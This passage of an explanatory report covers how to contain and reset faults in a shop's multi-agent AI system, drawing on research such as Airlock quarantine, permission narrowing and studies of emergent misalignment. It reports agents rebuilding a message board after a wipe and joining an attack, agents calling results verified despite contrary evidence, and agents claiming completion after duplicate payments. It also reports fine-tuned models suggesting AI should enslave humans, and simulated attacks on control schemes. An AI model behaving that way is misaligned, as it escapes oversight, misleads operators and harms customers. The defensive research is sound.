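The shop can build a more useful breaker by counting the refund forms that fail the 30-day check, which an ordinary program already runs on every form. Suppose the program normally rejects 2% of forms, and the breaker stops accepting forms from a cell if four or more in a batch of 20 are rejected. By chance alone, this would happen somewhere in the shop about once every two months. If the research agent has picked up the 90-day rule and 30% of its forms now fail, the breaker has an 89% chance of opening at the first full batch. The rejected forms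 would not have led to payments even without the breaker, but when it opens, staff learn that the same cell is probably sending customers false promises.

Small domains limit the damage, but they also make this kind of breaker slow. Each of the ten cells sends about 50 forms a day, so a batch of 20 takes nearly ten hours to fill. Counting all the cells together would fill a batch in under an hour, but only about two of the 20 forms would come from the faulty cell.

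### Checks on content

A program can compare a claim with a reference, or another model can judge whether the claim sounds right. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) combines both checks in one score, giving more weight to the reference where it is reliable and to the model's judgement where the reference is weak or incomplete. This is sensible, but it relies on the model most where its judgement is hard to check.

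Having agents check one another's work is an even weaker defence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs, and showed some of the agents a running count of earlier recommendations. The counts led to runaway cascades, in which the group's choices drifted further and further from the songs' own appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to this than people, and their cascades were less self-correcting. This is only indirect evidence, because taste in music is very different from returns policy, but it suggests that an easy precaution is not to show a reviewing agent how many others have already accepted a claim.

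An added reviewer may not review well. Xie and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,600 records from agent teams, in which verification failures were one of the three main groups of problems. This is one more reason to leave return dates to an ordinary program.

### Giving each agent less authority than its parent

Since some wrong answers will get through, the shop also has to limit what a misled agent can do. When the orchestrator hands a task to an agent, the orchestrator becomes that agent's parent. Under permission narrowing, the agent receives only a subset of its parent's rights and at most what remains of its parent's budget. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that the agent's reach then can't exceed its parent's.

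In this scheme, every resource has a blast value between 0 and 1 for how much damage it could contribute to. Each agent has a scope, which is the list of resources it may use, and a ceiling on total blast value. Its reach is

all resources in its scope with blast value ≤ ceiling − amount already spent

The proof is a short induction along the chain of agents:

1. The child's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and the rights that go with its role. It therefore contains nothing outside the parent's scope.
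2. The child's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and the parent's spending counts as already spent by the child. The child therefore has no more left to spend.
3. Anything the child can reach is in the parent's scope, and the parent could afford it too. The child's reach is a subset of the parent's.
4. The same argument holds between the child and any agent that it calls, and so on down the chain.

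Suppose looking up an order has a blast value of 0.1, sending an email 0.3 and making a payment 0.5. The orchestrator has a ceiling of 0.9 and has used 0.2, so it has 0.7 left and can take any one of these actions. It gives the refund agent a ceiling of 0.8 and permission to look up orders and make payments. The refund agent inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.6 left and can make a payment. That brings the total used to 0.7, leaving 0.1, which is enough only for a look-up. If the refund agent then calls a helper, the helper inherits the 0.7 and can't make a payment either.

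The proof assumes that software outside the model works out the scopes and keeps the running total, and that a resource has the same blast value for every agent. If a payment counted as 0.5 for the parent and 0.05 for the child, the child might reach a payment service that the parent could no longer use without exceeding its limit.

The theorem leaves two gaps. It still holds if every agent passes on all its rights, but then the last agent in the chain can do as much harm as the first. It also compares each child only with its parent, so if the orchestrator starts two refund agents with 0.6 left each, both could make a payment even though the orchestrator could have made only one. The shop can prevent this by having both agents draw on one shared counter.

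Muruaga tested a fuller version of the scheme, which also bans certain pairs of actions in one session, such as reading a confidential document and then writing to an outsider. To simulate an attacker with complete control of the model, the tests inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, data theft succeeded 75–100% of the time without the scheme, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with it. The success rate of attacks that manipulated records, such as by adding a calendar event, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

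The protection lowered agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when those actions were refused. It also depends on a complete list of banned pairs. In a separate set of 544 data-theft attempts, none succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did after one pair was removed.

An agent can still do harm with a single permitted action, and 60.4% of 510 such attacks succeeded despite the scheme. This limits how much the scheme can help the shop's email agent. That agent's whole job is to read a customer's record and then write to someone outside, so banning that combination would stop the service.

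Narrowing suits the refund agent much better. For each task, the orchestrator can pass on a permission that covers one order, up to the price paid, and expires after ten minutes. The task can then cost the shop no more than the price of one order, whatever the agent reads or misreads. These limits still allow a refund on a 60-day-old order, so the shop still needs the program that checks the date.

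### When the alert comes late

A wrong note can pass every check and violate no permissions, and staff may find it only after other agents have used it. Removing the source may then achieve little. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that communicated through a shared package store. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store, but within two days newly started agents had built a new message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

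Zhan and colleagues also reviewed the stop controls in seven widely used tools for building or connecting agents. None of them could find and stop the agents that had already read a faulty output. Some don't even guarantee that the agent they target will stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation request "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

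Their own system, Airlock, starts from a record of what each agent read. A supervising program runs on every machine, and agents have to go through it to send a message, read a shared file or operate a device. The agents never hold the device passwords. Each supervising program keeps its own ordered log, and a central coordinator combines the logs into a graph whose arrows point from each piece of work to whatever it influenced. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock assumes it used all of them.

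When an alert identifies a faulty output, the coordinator marks it as tainted and follows the arrows forward in time. A piece of work becomes tainted only if it used something that was already tainted at the time. Suppose the research agent writes the 90-day note at 10:00. A conversation that last read shared memory at 9:50 is clean, but one that read the note at 10:05 is tainted, as is a summary it writes at 10:20. If the email agent read that conversation's earlier notes at 10:02, it is still clean because the conversation had not yet read the tainted note, even though the map of the system shows a path to the email agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj's method, by contrast, blocks every agent downstream of a failed one, regardless of when it last read anything.

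### Quarantine or the cheapest cut

Full quarantine, the default of Airlock's two responses, pauses every tainted piece of work, revokes its ability to act on the outside world, and holds everything it has produced or is about to send. Airlock also pauses any clean work that becomes tainted later.

The other response is more selective. The operator lists protected effects, the external effects that tainted work must never cause. The coordinator maps the work in progress and every route from tainted work to a protected effect. It can block a route with a switch, such as pausing an agent, withdrawing one of its permissions or holding a single command. Each switch has a weight, an estimate of how much healthy work it would stop. The coordinator looks for the set of switches with the lowest total weight that blocks every route.

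The switches also have to work in time. One counts against an effect only if

time now + planning allowance + delay in reaching the machine < earliest time the effect can happen

The allowance is 50 milliseconds and the default delay is 400, so a switch can't be relied on to stop a lamp command due in 300 milliseconds.

Finding the least disruptive set of switches can be extremely hard, because one switch may block routes in several places, for example when agents share a password. It's easy when each agent's switches nest inside one another, as they usually do. For example, pausing an agent blocks all its actions, while withdrawing one permission blocks some of them. In these cases, a standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the exact answer in about 0.03 milliseconds.

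Agents keep working while these commands travel, so Airlock first applies its holds, then waits until every machine has confirmed them and the coordinator has read each log up to the point of confirmation. It then releases the holds it doesn't need. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted work can cause a protected effect after that moment, if the system meets their assumptions. In the main tests, that moment came a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert.

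### The smart-home test

In one test, a planning agent gave a home assistant a device schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant answered questions and switched a desk lamp, and the error stayed in its memory between conversations. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. There was an early alert, sent before the assistant had read the schedule, and a late one, sent 15 seconds after the assistant started work. The figures are averages over five runs.

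| Response | Tainted lamp commands after an early alert | Tainted lamp commands after a late alert | Wrong answers after a late alert | Automation commands after a late alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
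| Airlock, cheapest cut | 0 | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source worked perfectly if it happened before anyone had read the source, but had no effect after that. With the early alert, it was the best response, since the assistant then answered all 45 questions correctly. Airlock averaged only nine correct answers, because in four of five runs its holds took effect after the assistant had read the schedule.

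With the late alert, stopping the team did as well as full quarantine. Both shut down the assistant and spared the automation agent. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy automation.

The least disruptive cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp. The assistant kept giving wrong answers because Zhan and colleagues had deliberately left answers off the list of protected effects. The shop would have to put emails on its list, or Airlock would stop the refunds but still let emails with false promises go out.

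When the alert came late, the assistant gave no correct answers, whichever response to the fault was used, because the bad schedule was already in its memory and containment doesn't remove what is stored there.

### Larger tests

Zhan and colleagues ran Airlock in 1,832 runs on a test system, 161 runs with language models and real lamps, and 24,266 simulations. The main comparison used 54 runs with faults in larger workflows, where errors often crossed from one team to another:

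| Response | Runs with no tainted effect after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream in the plan | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected effects | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, cheapest cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team looks much worse here than in the smart home, where the team happened to include the only affected agent. Existing frameworks had similar problems. With Google's A2A, cancelling the faulty agent prevented later tainted effects in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 but lost all unfinished work.

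The record of who read what seems to matter more than optimising the choice of switches. A simpler version that only held tainted outputs and effects, and paused no agents, also passed all 54 runs and kept 94% of healthy work. Choosing switches by a rule of thumb did as well as finding the optimal cut. Over 48 matched runs, the difference between full quarantine and the optimal cut was small enough to be due to chance. It became large only when tainted agents kept taking new unauthorised actions at the highest rate tested. In ten runs at that rate, the cut kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

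The runs with language models used meeting rooms with lamps, announcements and a shared calendar. Researchers corrupted one booking, and the model that read it treated it as correct in every faulted run. Airlock's two responses, full quarantine and the least disruptive cut, both blocked every wrong lamp command and announcement after the alert. When the main planner had read the bad booking, full quarantine left the assistant unable to respond, while the least disruptive cut let it answer five of six questions correctly.

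With everything recorded, each hand-off between agents took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, compared with at most 0.05 seconds in A2A. Whole workflows still finished within 8.5% of A2A's time, because the agents' own work took much longer than the hand-offs.

### What Airlock depends on

In these comparisons, the researchers identified the faulty output for Airlock. Real alerts often report only a symptom, such as a customer complaint about a refused refund. In 36 runs with such alerts, Airlock started from the symptom and ranked the true source second every time. Containment still worked in the 27 runs where everything harmful lay downstream of the symptom. It failed in all nine runs where a corrupted master plan had also caused errors in other branches. *CASPIAN* (2026) addresses the problem of tracing a cascade to its source while it is still running. It argues that existing defences mostly examine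 individual messages or text, and miss how an error moves from one channel to another.

Airlock can follow only what passes through its supervising programs, so it would lose track of the 90-day rule once a customer quoted it back to the shop.

The supervising programs and the coordinator also have to be trustworthy. Airlock's guarantee holds if they crash or lose contact, but not if they send false reports, and it doesn't cover agents that deliberately try to evade the controls. A shop that relies on Airlock would therefore have to add the supervising programs and the coordinator to its protected core.

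The coordinator can also fall behind. With 63 agents, the logs reached it up to 90 seconds late in a typical run. It did not confirm containment in any of 22 runs, and all but one had tainted effects after the alert. It did detect that it lacked information, and it correctly kept its holds in place. Zhan and colleagues put the practical limit of this version at roughly ten agents on three machines. The shop's ten cells have 30 agents in total, so each cell would need its own coordinator.

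Airlock marks work as tainted if it was exposed to an error, even if the error did not influence it. In a trial with three coding assistants, three outdated pieces of text led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 messages on a shared board. It also marked agents that read a faulty document to repair it, so people need a way to declare repaired work clean.

It also can't take back effects that have already happened, such as the seven tainted lamp commands that went out in the smart home before the late alert.

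### Tracing the 90-day note

The shop can get most of the benefit without the optimiser. Its harness already handles every read and write of shared memory, so it can log which conversation read which note and when.

Suppose the research agent writes the 90-day note at 10:00, and the hourly check against the written policy finds it at 10:50. In those 50 minutes, about 35 conversations have started in that cell. If 5% of them read the note, as estimated earlier, the log will list about two affected conversations, plus any that read something those two wrote. The harness pauses them, holds their unsent emails and refund forms, and hides their new notes from the other agents. Staff then take over the paused conversations, which takes about ten minutes for two, compared with nearly three hours for all 35.

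This quarantine would miss a customer who comes back and quotes the promise. To cover that case, the shop can flag the accounts of everyone in a tainted conversation and send their next messages to staff. A person should decide when to remove the flag, because an agent that reads the old promise to make that decision may treat it as valid again.

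## Deciding what can be reset

Quarantine pauses the conversations that read the 90-day note, but the false rule is still in their context. Before agents can resume that work, the shop has to decide how much to return to a known good state. Resetting too little leaves the error in place, while resetting too much throws away good work and may even cause the shop to pay customers twice.

### Restarting as the normal way to recover

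Most software can stop in two ways, by an orderly shutdown or by crashing. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes keeping only the crash. Programs have to survive crashes anyway, so a separate shutdown procedure mostly adds code that can go wrong. Restarting after a crash can also be faster. In a casual comparison, Windows XP took 48 seconds to restart after a crash and 61 seconds to restart cleanly.

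In a crash-only system, the off switch is outside the part it stops. For example, cutting the power to a virtual machine works even if every program on it has frozen. The recovery code also runs at every start, so engineers find its bugs during normal operation instead of in an emergency.

A microreboot restarts one component while the rest of the program keeps running. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested this in *Microreboot* on an auction site modelled on eBay. Microreboots fixed most of the failures that a full restart fixed, about ten times faster and with about a tenth of the lost work. Some components couldn't restart alone because others held references to them, so the system restarted each of these with everything that depended on it, directly or indirectly. It found those dependents with the same search the shop used to trace its failure domains. In *Improving Availability with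 Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) restart a minimal set of components first, then a larger set if that doesn't work.

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson built for telephone switches, can restart a crashed module without affecting the rest of the program (Wikipedia, *Crash-only software*). Erlang programmers usually arrange this with a supervision tree, in which each working process has a supervisor, a process that only starts and restarts the ones below it. The programmer decides whether a crash restarts only the crashed process or its neighbours too. The programmer also sets a limit, such as three restarts in a minute, because a process that keeps crashing probably has a problem that restarting can't fix. Past that limit, the supervisor shuts down everything below it and then itself, which leaves the problem to the supervisor above.

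All of these methods require lasting state to be stored outside the part that restarts. Candea and Kawamoto's team tested two stores for the details of a user's visit, such as items selected for bidding. The first was in the same running program as the auction software and was fast, but it survived only microreboots. The second was on separate machines and survived a restart of the whole server.

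Agents seem well suited to crash-only design, but restarting one often won't fix its error. A hosted model typically keeps nothing between requests, and the harness sends it the conversation each time. If the harness saves the conversation outside the agent process, that process can crash and resume. Restarting fixes ordinary software because the error is usually in the temporary state that the restart discards, whereas an agent's error is often in the conversation or the notes, which a crash-only design deliberately preserves.

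### What a reset does to each kind of state

| State | What a reset restores | What it loses | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A fresh start, with no frozen calls or leaked memory | Work in progress | Everything saved elsewhere, errors included |
| Conversation context | The messages up to a chosen point | Later messages, and the agent's knowledge of what it has since done | Notes it wrote, payments and emails |
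| Long-term memory | The notes in the last good copy | Correct notes written since | The same error in open conversations and in customers' inboxes |
| Files and databases | Records as of the last backup | Genuine orders and corrections since | Anything that agents or customers learned from the newer records |
| External effects | Nothing | Possibly the shop's own record of them | The payment or the email |

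Products that offer "checkpoints" cover different rows of this table. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has checkpoints that let a workflow resume from an earlier step but don't undo a database update. Sandbox products such as E2B restore files and running programs, but nothing outside the sandbox.

Restoring one part of a system without the others can leave the system in a state it was never in before. Guo's team gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

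The Planarian system saves files and running processes together. For each change to a supported remote service, it also records an action that would reverse the change. To go back, it restores the sandbox and carries out the reversals. In system and database administration tasks, Planarian added 1–3% to completion time. It can undo remote changes only in services for which somebody has defined a reversal, and the shop's email service isn't one of them.

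The agent also needs to know that its state has been restored, because its history may describe changes that were undone. Deleting the history would hide what went wrong. Planarian keeps a summary of failed attempts outside the restored state and gives it to the agent afterwards. The shop could do the same, but a summary that mentions the 90-day rule might spread it again. It is safer to state the correct rule, "customers have 30 days to return goods", and leave out the wrong one.

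### How often a restore would have helped

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where each fault entered. The runs came from two public collections, with 88 from Who&When. The tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes. A separate copy of Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It had to cite a specific step for every claim about timing.

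In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered early, 18% of the way through, and the failing output appeared after a further 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 34 faults entered while an agent was carrying out a step and 24 while it was planning. The most common kinds were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

Wang and colleagues sort a system's state into six kinds, such as task knowledge, messages between agents, and outside files and services. They call these kinds "domains", but they are not failure domains in the sense used so far. The error stayed in one kind in 10 runs, reached two in 42, and three or more in 43. Typically an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it, much as the 90-day note spread.

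In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, agents had the evidence but didn't act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs and only acknowledged it in 19. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response removed the whole error, and the agents usually changed their next action while keeping the belief behind it.

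According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the stopping rule, so it would have recurred after a restore. In the other four, the error had already reached shared state, which a local restore doesn't cover.

These are a model's judgements about what would have happened. Nobody restored an agent and reran it, or tried any of the other controls the annotations recommend. A model's output varies, so a second attempt might have produced a better plan in some of the 56 runs and repeated the mistake in some of the 35. Nobody checked the annotations by hand, although the recorded origin was within one step of an earlier human label in 52 of the 88 Who&When runs.

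The study sampled only failed runs, which leaves out any run in which agents noticed an error and fixed it, so it can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. It is better evidence of how old a copy has to be to be clean. In a 50-step run with these median timings, the fault enters at about step 9 and shows at about step 42. If the harness saves a copy every five steps, the seven newest copies all contain the fault.

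It can also be hard to tell which part needs the reset. A text search of the raw Who&When records, done independently of the human labels, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs, so an engineer who trusted their labels would have reset a part that had nothing to do with the answer.

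### Paying twice after a restore

None of those failures involved money, and a restore is riskier when an agent has already acted on the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent to its state before a payment can bring back a one-time approval that it has already used. The agent then has permission to pay again and no memory of the first payment.

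Payment services use reference numbers to detect repeated requests. This works well for ordinary programs, because a restored program can send the same request again. A restored agent writes a new request, and if the model generates the reference number, that number will be new too, so the service treats the two requests as separate, legitimate payments.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point before an irreversible payment ten times, and it repeated the payment every time. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The test used simulated outside services and only one model, so the 100% rate can't be generalized. But a better model wouldn't necessarily help, since nothing in the restored conversation shows that the payment happened. Setting the model to its least random mode wouldn't reliably prevent duplicates either, because rounding differences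 in the chips can still change its output.

Agent frameworks don't reliably prevent finished work from being repeated when a run resumes. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five and found no two that behaved alike. LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, repeated work it had already recorded as finished when a process died abruptly. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. When Khan had several processes resume the same paused approval in LangGraph at once, every one of them carried out the approved action in most tests.

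### Ways to prevent or repair a repeat

#### Recorded intent

The harness can record an operation before starting it. As Jarmak describes, the entry includes an identifier, so a replacement worker can find the unfinished entry and retry the operation under the same identifier.

An agent's own record isn't enough to show whether an action went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where a service completed the action but its reply was lost. Retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Giving the agent a private journal but no way to ask the service what had happened reduced this only to 52%. The main tests used two small, older models, but a stronger model couldn't tell from the journal whether the action had gone through either.

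It is better to ask the service whether an action happened before retrying it, but this can still fail. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When the action had finished and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56%. An agent cannot tell a lost request from a late one until the late one takes effect, so an agent that eventually retries lost requests will sometimes duplicate late ones.

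Waiting solves this only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. In tests with delays of up to two hours, assuming a limit of one hour led to the right result in 84% of episodes, which took 50 simulated minutes on average.

#### Stable identifiers

If the service carries out requests with the same identifier at most once, the harness can keep resending a request until it gets an answer, whatever happened to the first attempt. When Li allowed identifiers on every action that wasn't already safe to repeat, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reused the original identifier in 432 retries of late requests, and none of these caused a duplicate. In two other retries the agent made up a new identifier, and both caused duplicates. The harness should therefore create the identifier and prevent the model from changing it.

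An identifier prevents duplicates only if the service supports it. In tests by Sah and colleagues, identifiers reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because three of the twelve tasks used a service that supported them. Those three tasks had no duplicates.

The shop also shouldn't rely on agents to report repeats. Li found that agents declared the task complete in 90% of episodes where they had duplicated something.

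#### Rejecting superseded workers

A worker that seems dead may only be slow, and it may resume after its replacement has taken over. Engineers handle this with fencing, in which each new worker gets a higher number and the protected service rejects any request with an old one. Jarmak points out that the old worker may be working correctly, because it has not received notice that it lost its authority. The service, not the worker, therefore has to do the check.

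Khan fixed the repeated approvals in a similar way. Each process had to claim the approval in a shared store before doing anything. In each of ten repetitions, exactly one process succeeded.

#### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets an effect without erasing it. The shop could charge back a mistaken refund or email a correction. Candea and Fox list three options for an operation that isn't safe to repeat: compensating for it, rolling it back or tolerating the inconsistency.

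Compensation can fail because the customer disputes the new charge or has already posted a parcel in response to the first email. Each compensation also needs its own identifier, since the system could otherwise apply it twice after a crash halfway through. For a duplicate $5 voucher, the shop may do best to accept the loss and leave the customer alone.

### A crash between the refund and its record

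Suppose a customer returns a $60 coat, and the shop handles the refund like this:

1. The warehouse scans the coat and gives the return a number, 7731.
2. The refund agent approves $60. The harness adds "7731, $60, pending" to the protected log.
3. The harness sends the refund to the payment service with 7731 as its reference.
4. The payment service pays and replies.
5. The harness adds "7731, paid" to the log.

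The harness crashes between steps 4 and 5. Sah and colleagues list a crash at this point among their faults but didn't test it. A new copy of the harness finds the pending log entry from step 2 and resends reference 7731. The payment service recognises it and returns its earlier answer, and the harness writes "paid". Without that log entry, a new copy of the refund agent would find a returned coat and no record of a refund, and would pay again.

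| When the harness crashes | What the log shows | Whether the customer has the money | What the replacement does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | Nothing | No | Starts the refund from the beginning |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | Pending | No | Resends 7731, and the service pays |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | Pending | Perhaps | Resends 7731, and the service pays only once |
| Between steps 4 and 5 | Pending | Yes | Resends 7731, and the service repeats its answer |
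| After step 5 | Paid | Yes | Nothing |

The replacement can't distinguish the three pending cases and doesn't need to. It also shouldn't rerun the model's decision, because the model might deduct postage this time and approve $55, and a payment service may reject a reference it has already received if the amount is different.

The reference number has to identify exactly one refund. If the harness used the order number, a customer who returned two coats from one order would get a refund for only one. If it built the reference from the agent's stated reason, a retry with different wording would produce a new reference and could issue a second refund. A number from the warehouse avoids both problems because no model writes it. The shop should also check how long the payment service keeps a reference, since a retry after that would count as a new refund.

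The old harness may still be running, only slowly. An outside payment service won't check the shop's worker numbers, so the shop needs to put a small program in front of the service. This program holds the payment password and rejects requests from workers that have been replaced. Fencing can't cancel a request that has already passed through the program, but the reference number prevents that request from causing a duplicate payment.

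Crashes like this would cost the shop little even with no protection. Suppose each of the ten cells crashes once a week, handles 50 refunds a day, and takes 20 seconds to process each one. Each cell would then be processing a refund about 1.2% of the time, so crashes would interrupt about six refunds a year across all ten cells. Paying all six twice would cost $360.

A large restore is far more expensive. Suppose staff find corrupted records at midnight and restore the order database to its state at noon. The database loses its records of about 250 refunds, but the customers still have the money. If the agents processed those requests again, they could pay out another $15,000. The log of intents must therefore stay outside anything a restore rewinds, and staff should compare the restored database with the payment service's records before they let refunds resume.

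### Choosing how much to reset

Candea and Kawamoto's team recommend trying a microreboot first even when nobody knows whether it will work, since a failed attempt costs so little time. That is good advice for crashes but less so for wrong answers. Let a small reset take s minutes and work with probability p, and let a large one take L minutes and always work. If the small reset fails, it takes d minutes for anyone to notice. Starting small saves time on average if

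s + (1 − p) × d < p × L

Suppose the small reset takes one minute and the large one 30. After a crash, the shop notices within a minute if an agent is still down, so starting with the small reset saves time on average if it works more than about 6% of the time. A wrong note can go unnoticed for an hour, so in that case the small reset has to work at least 68% of the time. According to the annotations, a simple restore would have saved 37% of the 95 failed runs. If the shop's figure were similar, it would lose time on average by restoring a conversation first to fix a wrong note.

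The shop can improve the odds by finding out what the fault reached before it resets anything. A workable rule is to reset the smallest set of parts that contains the fault's origin and everything tainted by it, after changing whatever would cause the fault again. In order:

1. Stop the affected agents and withdraw the old workers' authority to act.
2. Use the log to find where the fault entered and what has used it since.
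3. Correct the cause if it lies outside the parts to be reset, such as a badly worded promotion.
4. Settle every pending payment and email under its original identifier.
5. Reset the tainted parts to a copy from before the fault entered, and watch for the same fault with a check that can detect it.
6. If the fault returns, widen the reset to the whole cell. If it returns again, hand the cell's customers to staff.

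| Fault | What to reset | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent freezes | Its process | Nothing |
| An agent repeats the same search | Its context, back to before the loop | The search result or instruction that set it off |
| The 90-day note | The note, and every conversation and note that used it | The wording of the promotion |
| The orchestrator gives every agent a false instruction | All contexts in the cell since that instruction | The instruction |
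| The supplier's new model confuses dates | Work done since the change | The model version |

For the 90-day note, deleting the tainted notes is better than restoring last night's copy of the memory, because restoring it would also erase every correct note written since. But finding every tainted note requires a complete log of who read what. If the log has gaps, the shop should restore the whole copy and accept that agents will have to look some things up again.

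## Partitioning and resetting the model itself

Restoring the shop's memory does not fix a fault in the model's weights. If training left the model accepting customers' dates too readily, it will write another wrong note. The shop would like to confine a fault to one part of the model and reset only that part, as it does with its agents. That requires several failure domains within one neural network.

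Ordinary training doesn't partition a model. For each example, a program measures the error in the model's answer and computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce that error. Any example can change almost any weight, and the network uses the same weights for refunds, emails and everything else.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In an experiment first released in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a small change to a model can affect unrelated behavior. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with answers that contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the work, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated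 to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. In the other, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second control contained all of the insecure code, that code can't have been enough by itself to cause broad misalignment. Betley's team suggested that the effect depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions.

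Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler patterns, called features, and looked for those that had grown stronger after fine-tuning. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked them to web text about villains and domination.

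The most likely explanation is that the model had learned the villain character from its original training text, and fine-tuning led it to act as that character. If so, the fault spreads through a part of the model that every task uses, and a boundary around "coding" would not have stopped it.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

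### Cures that leave the fault in place

Wang's team found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment on their tests. Such a reset would take very little training, but other results make it look less dependable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost instant recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

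Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies and found that each could leave misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts:

- Mixing in good data. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a prompt told it to format answers as a Python string, as a programmer might, the figure was 22.3%.
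- Training on good data afterwards. After 10,000 good examples, the rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python prompt. This was much the better result, though still about ten times the rate without the prompt.
- Presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable during training. Models trained on the "teaching" control looked fine on the standard questions, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

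This matters to the shop because its harness wraps every request in the same unusual format. A supplier could test a model on ordinary chats, find no problems, and sell the shop a model that misbehaves when it receives requests in that format.

### Routing the lessons to chosen weights

Gradient routing tries to build the missing boundaries during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, label some of the training examples and use the labels to decide which weights each example may change. To make a topic removable, they follow three steps:

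1. Expand: add spare neurons to the network.
2. Route: when an example on the chosen topic comes up, block or reduce its changes to the original neurons in selected layers, so that the spare ones do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the spare neurons after training, then train briefly on other data to repair any damage.

An engineer with perfect labels could leave those examples out. Routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region of the model has specialised in a topic, unlabelled examples on that topic tend to change that region too. The researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal activity, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

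Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much learning leaks past the boundary. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, routing the Spanish to one part of the network but leaving a fifth of it unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leak of 0.7%.

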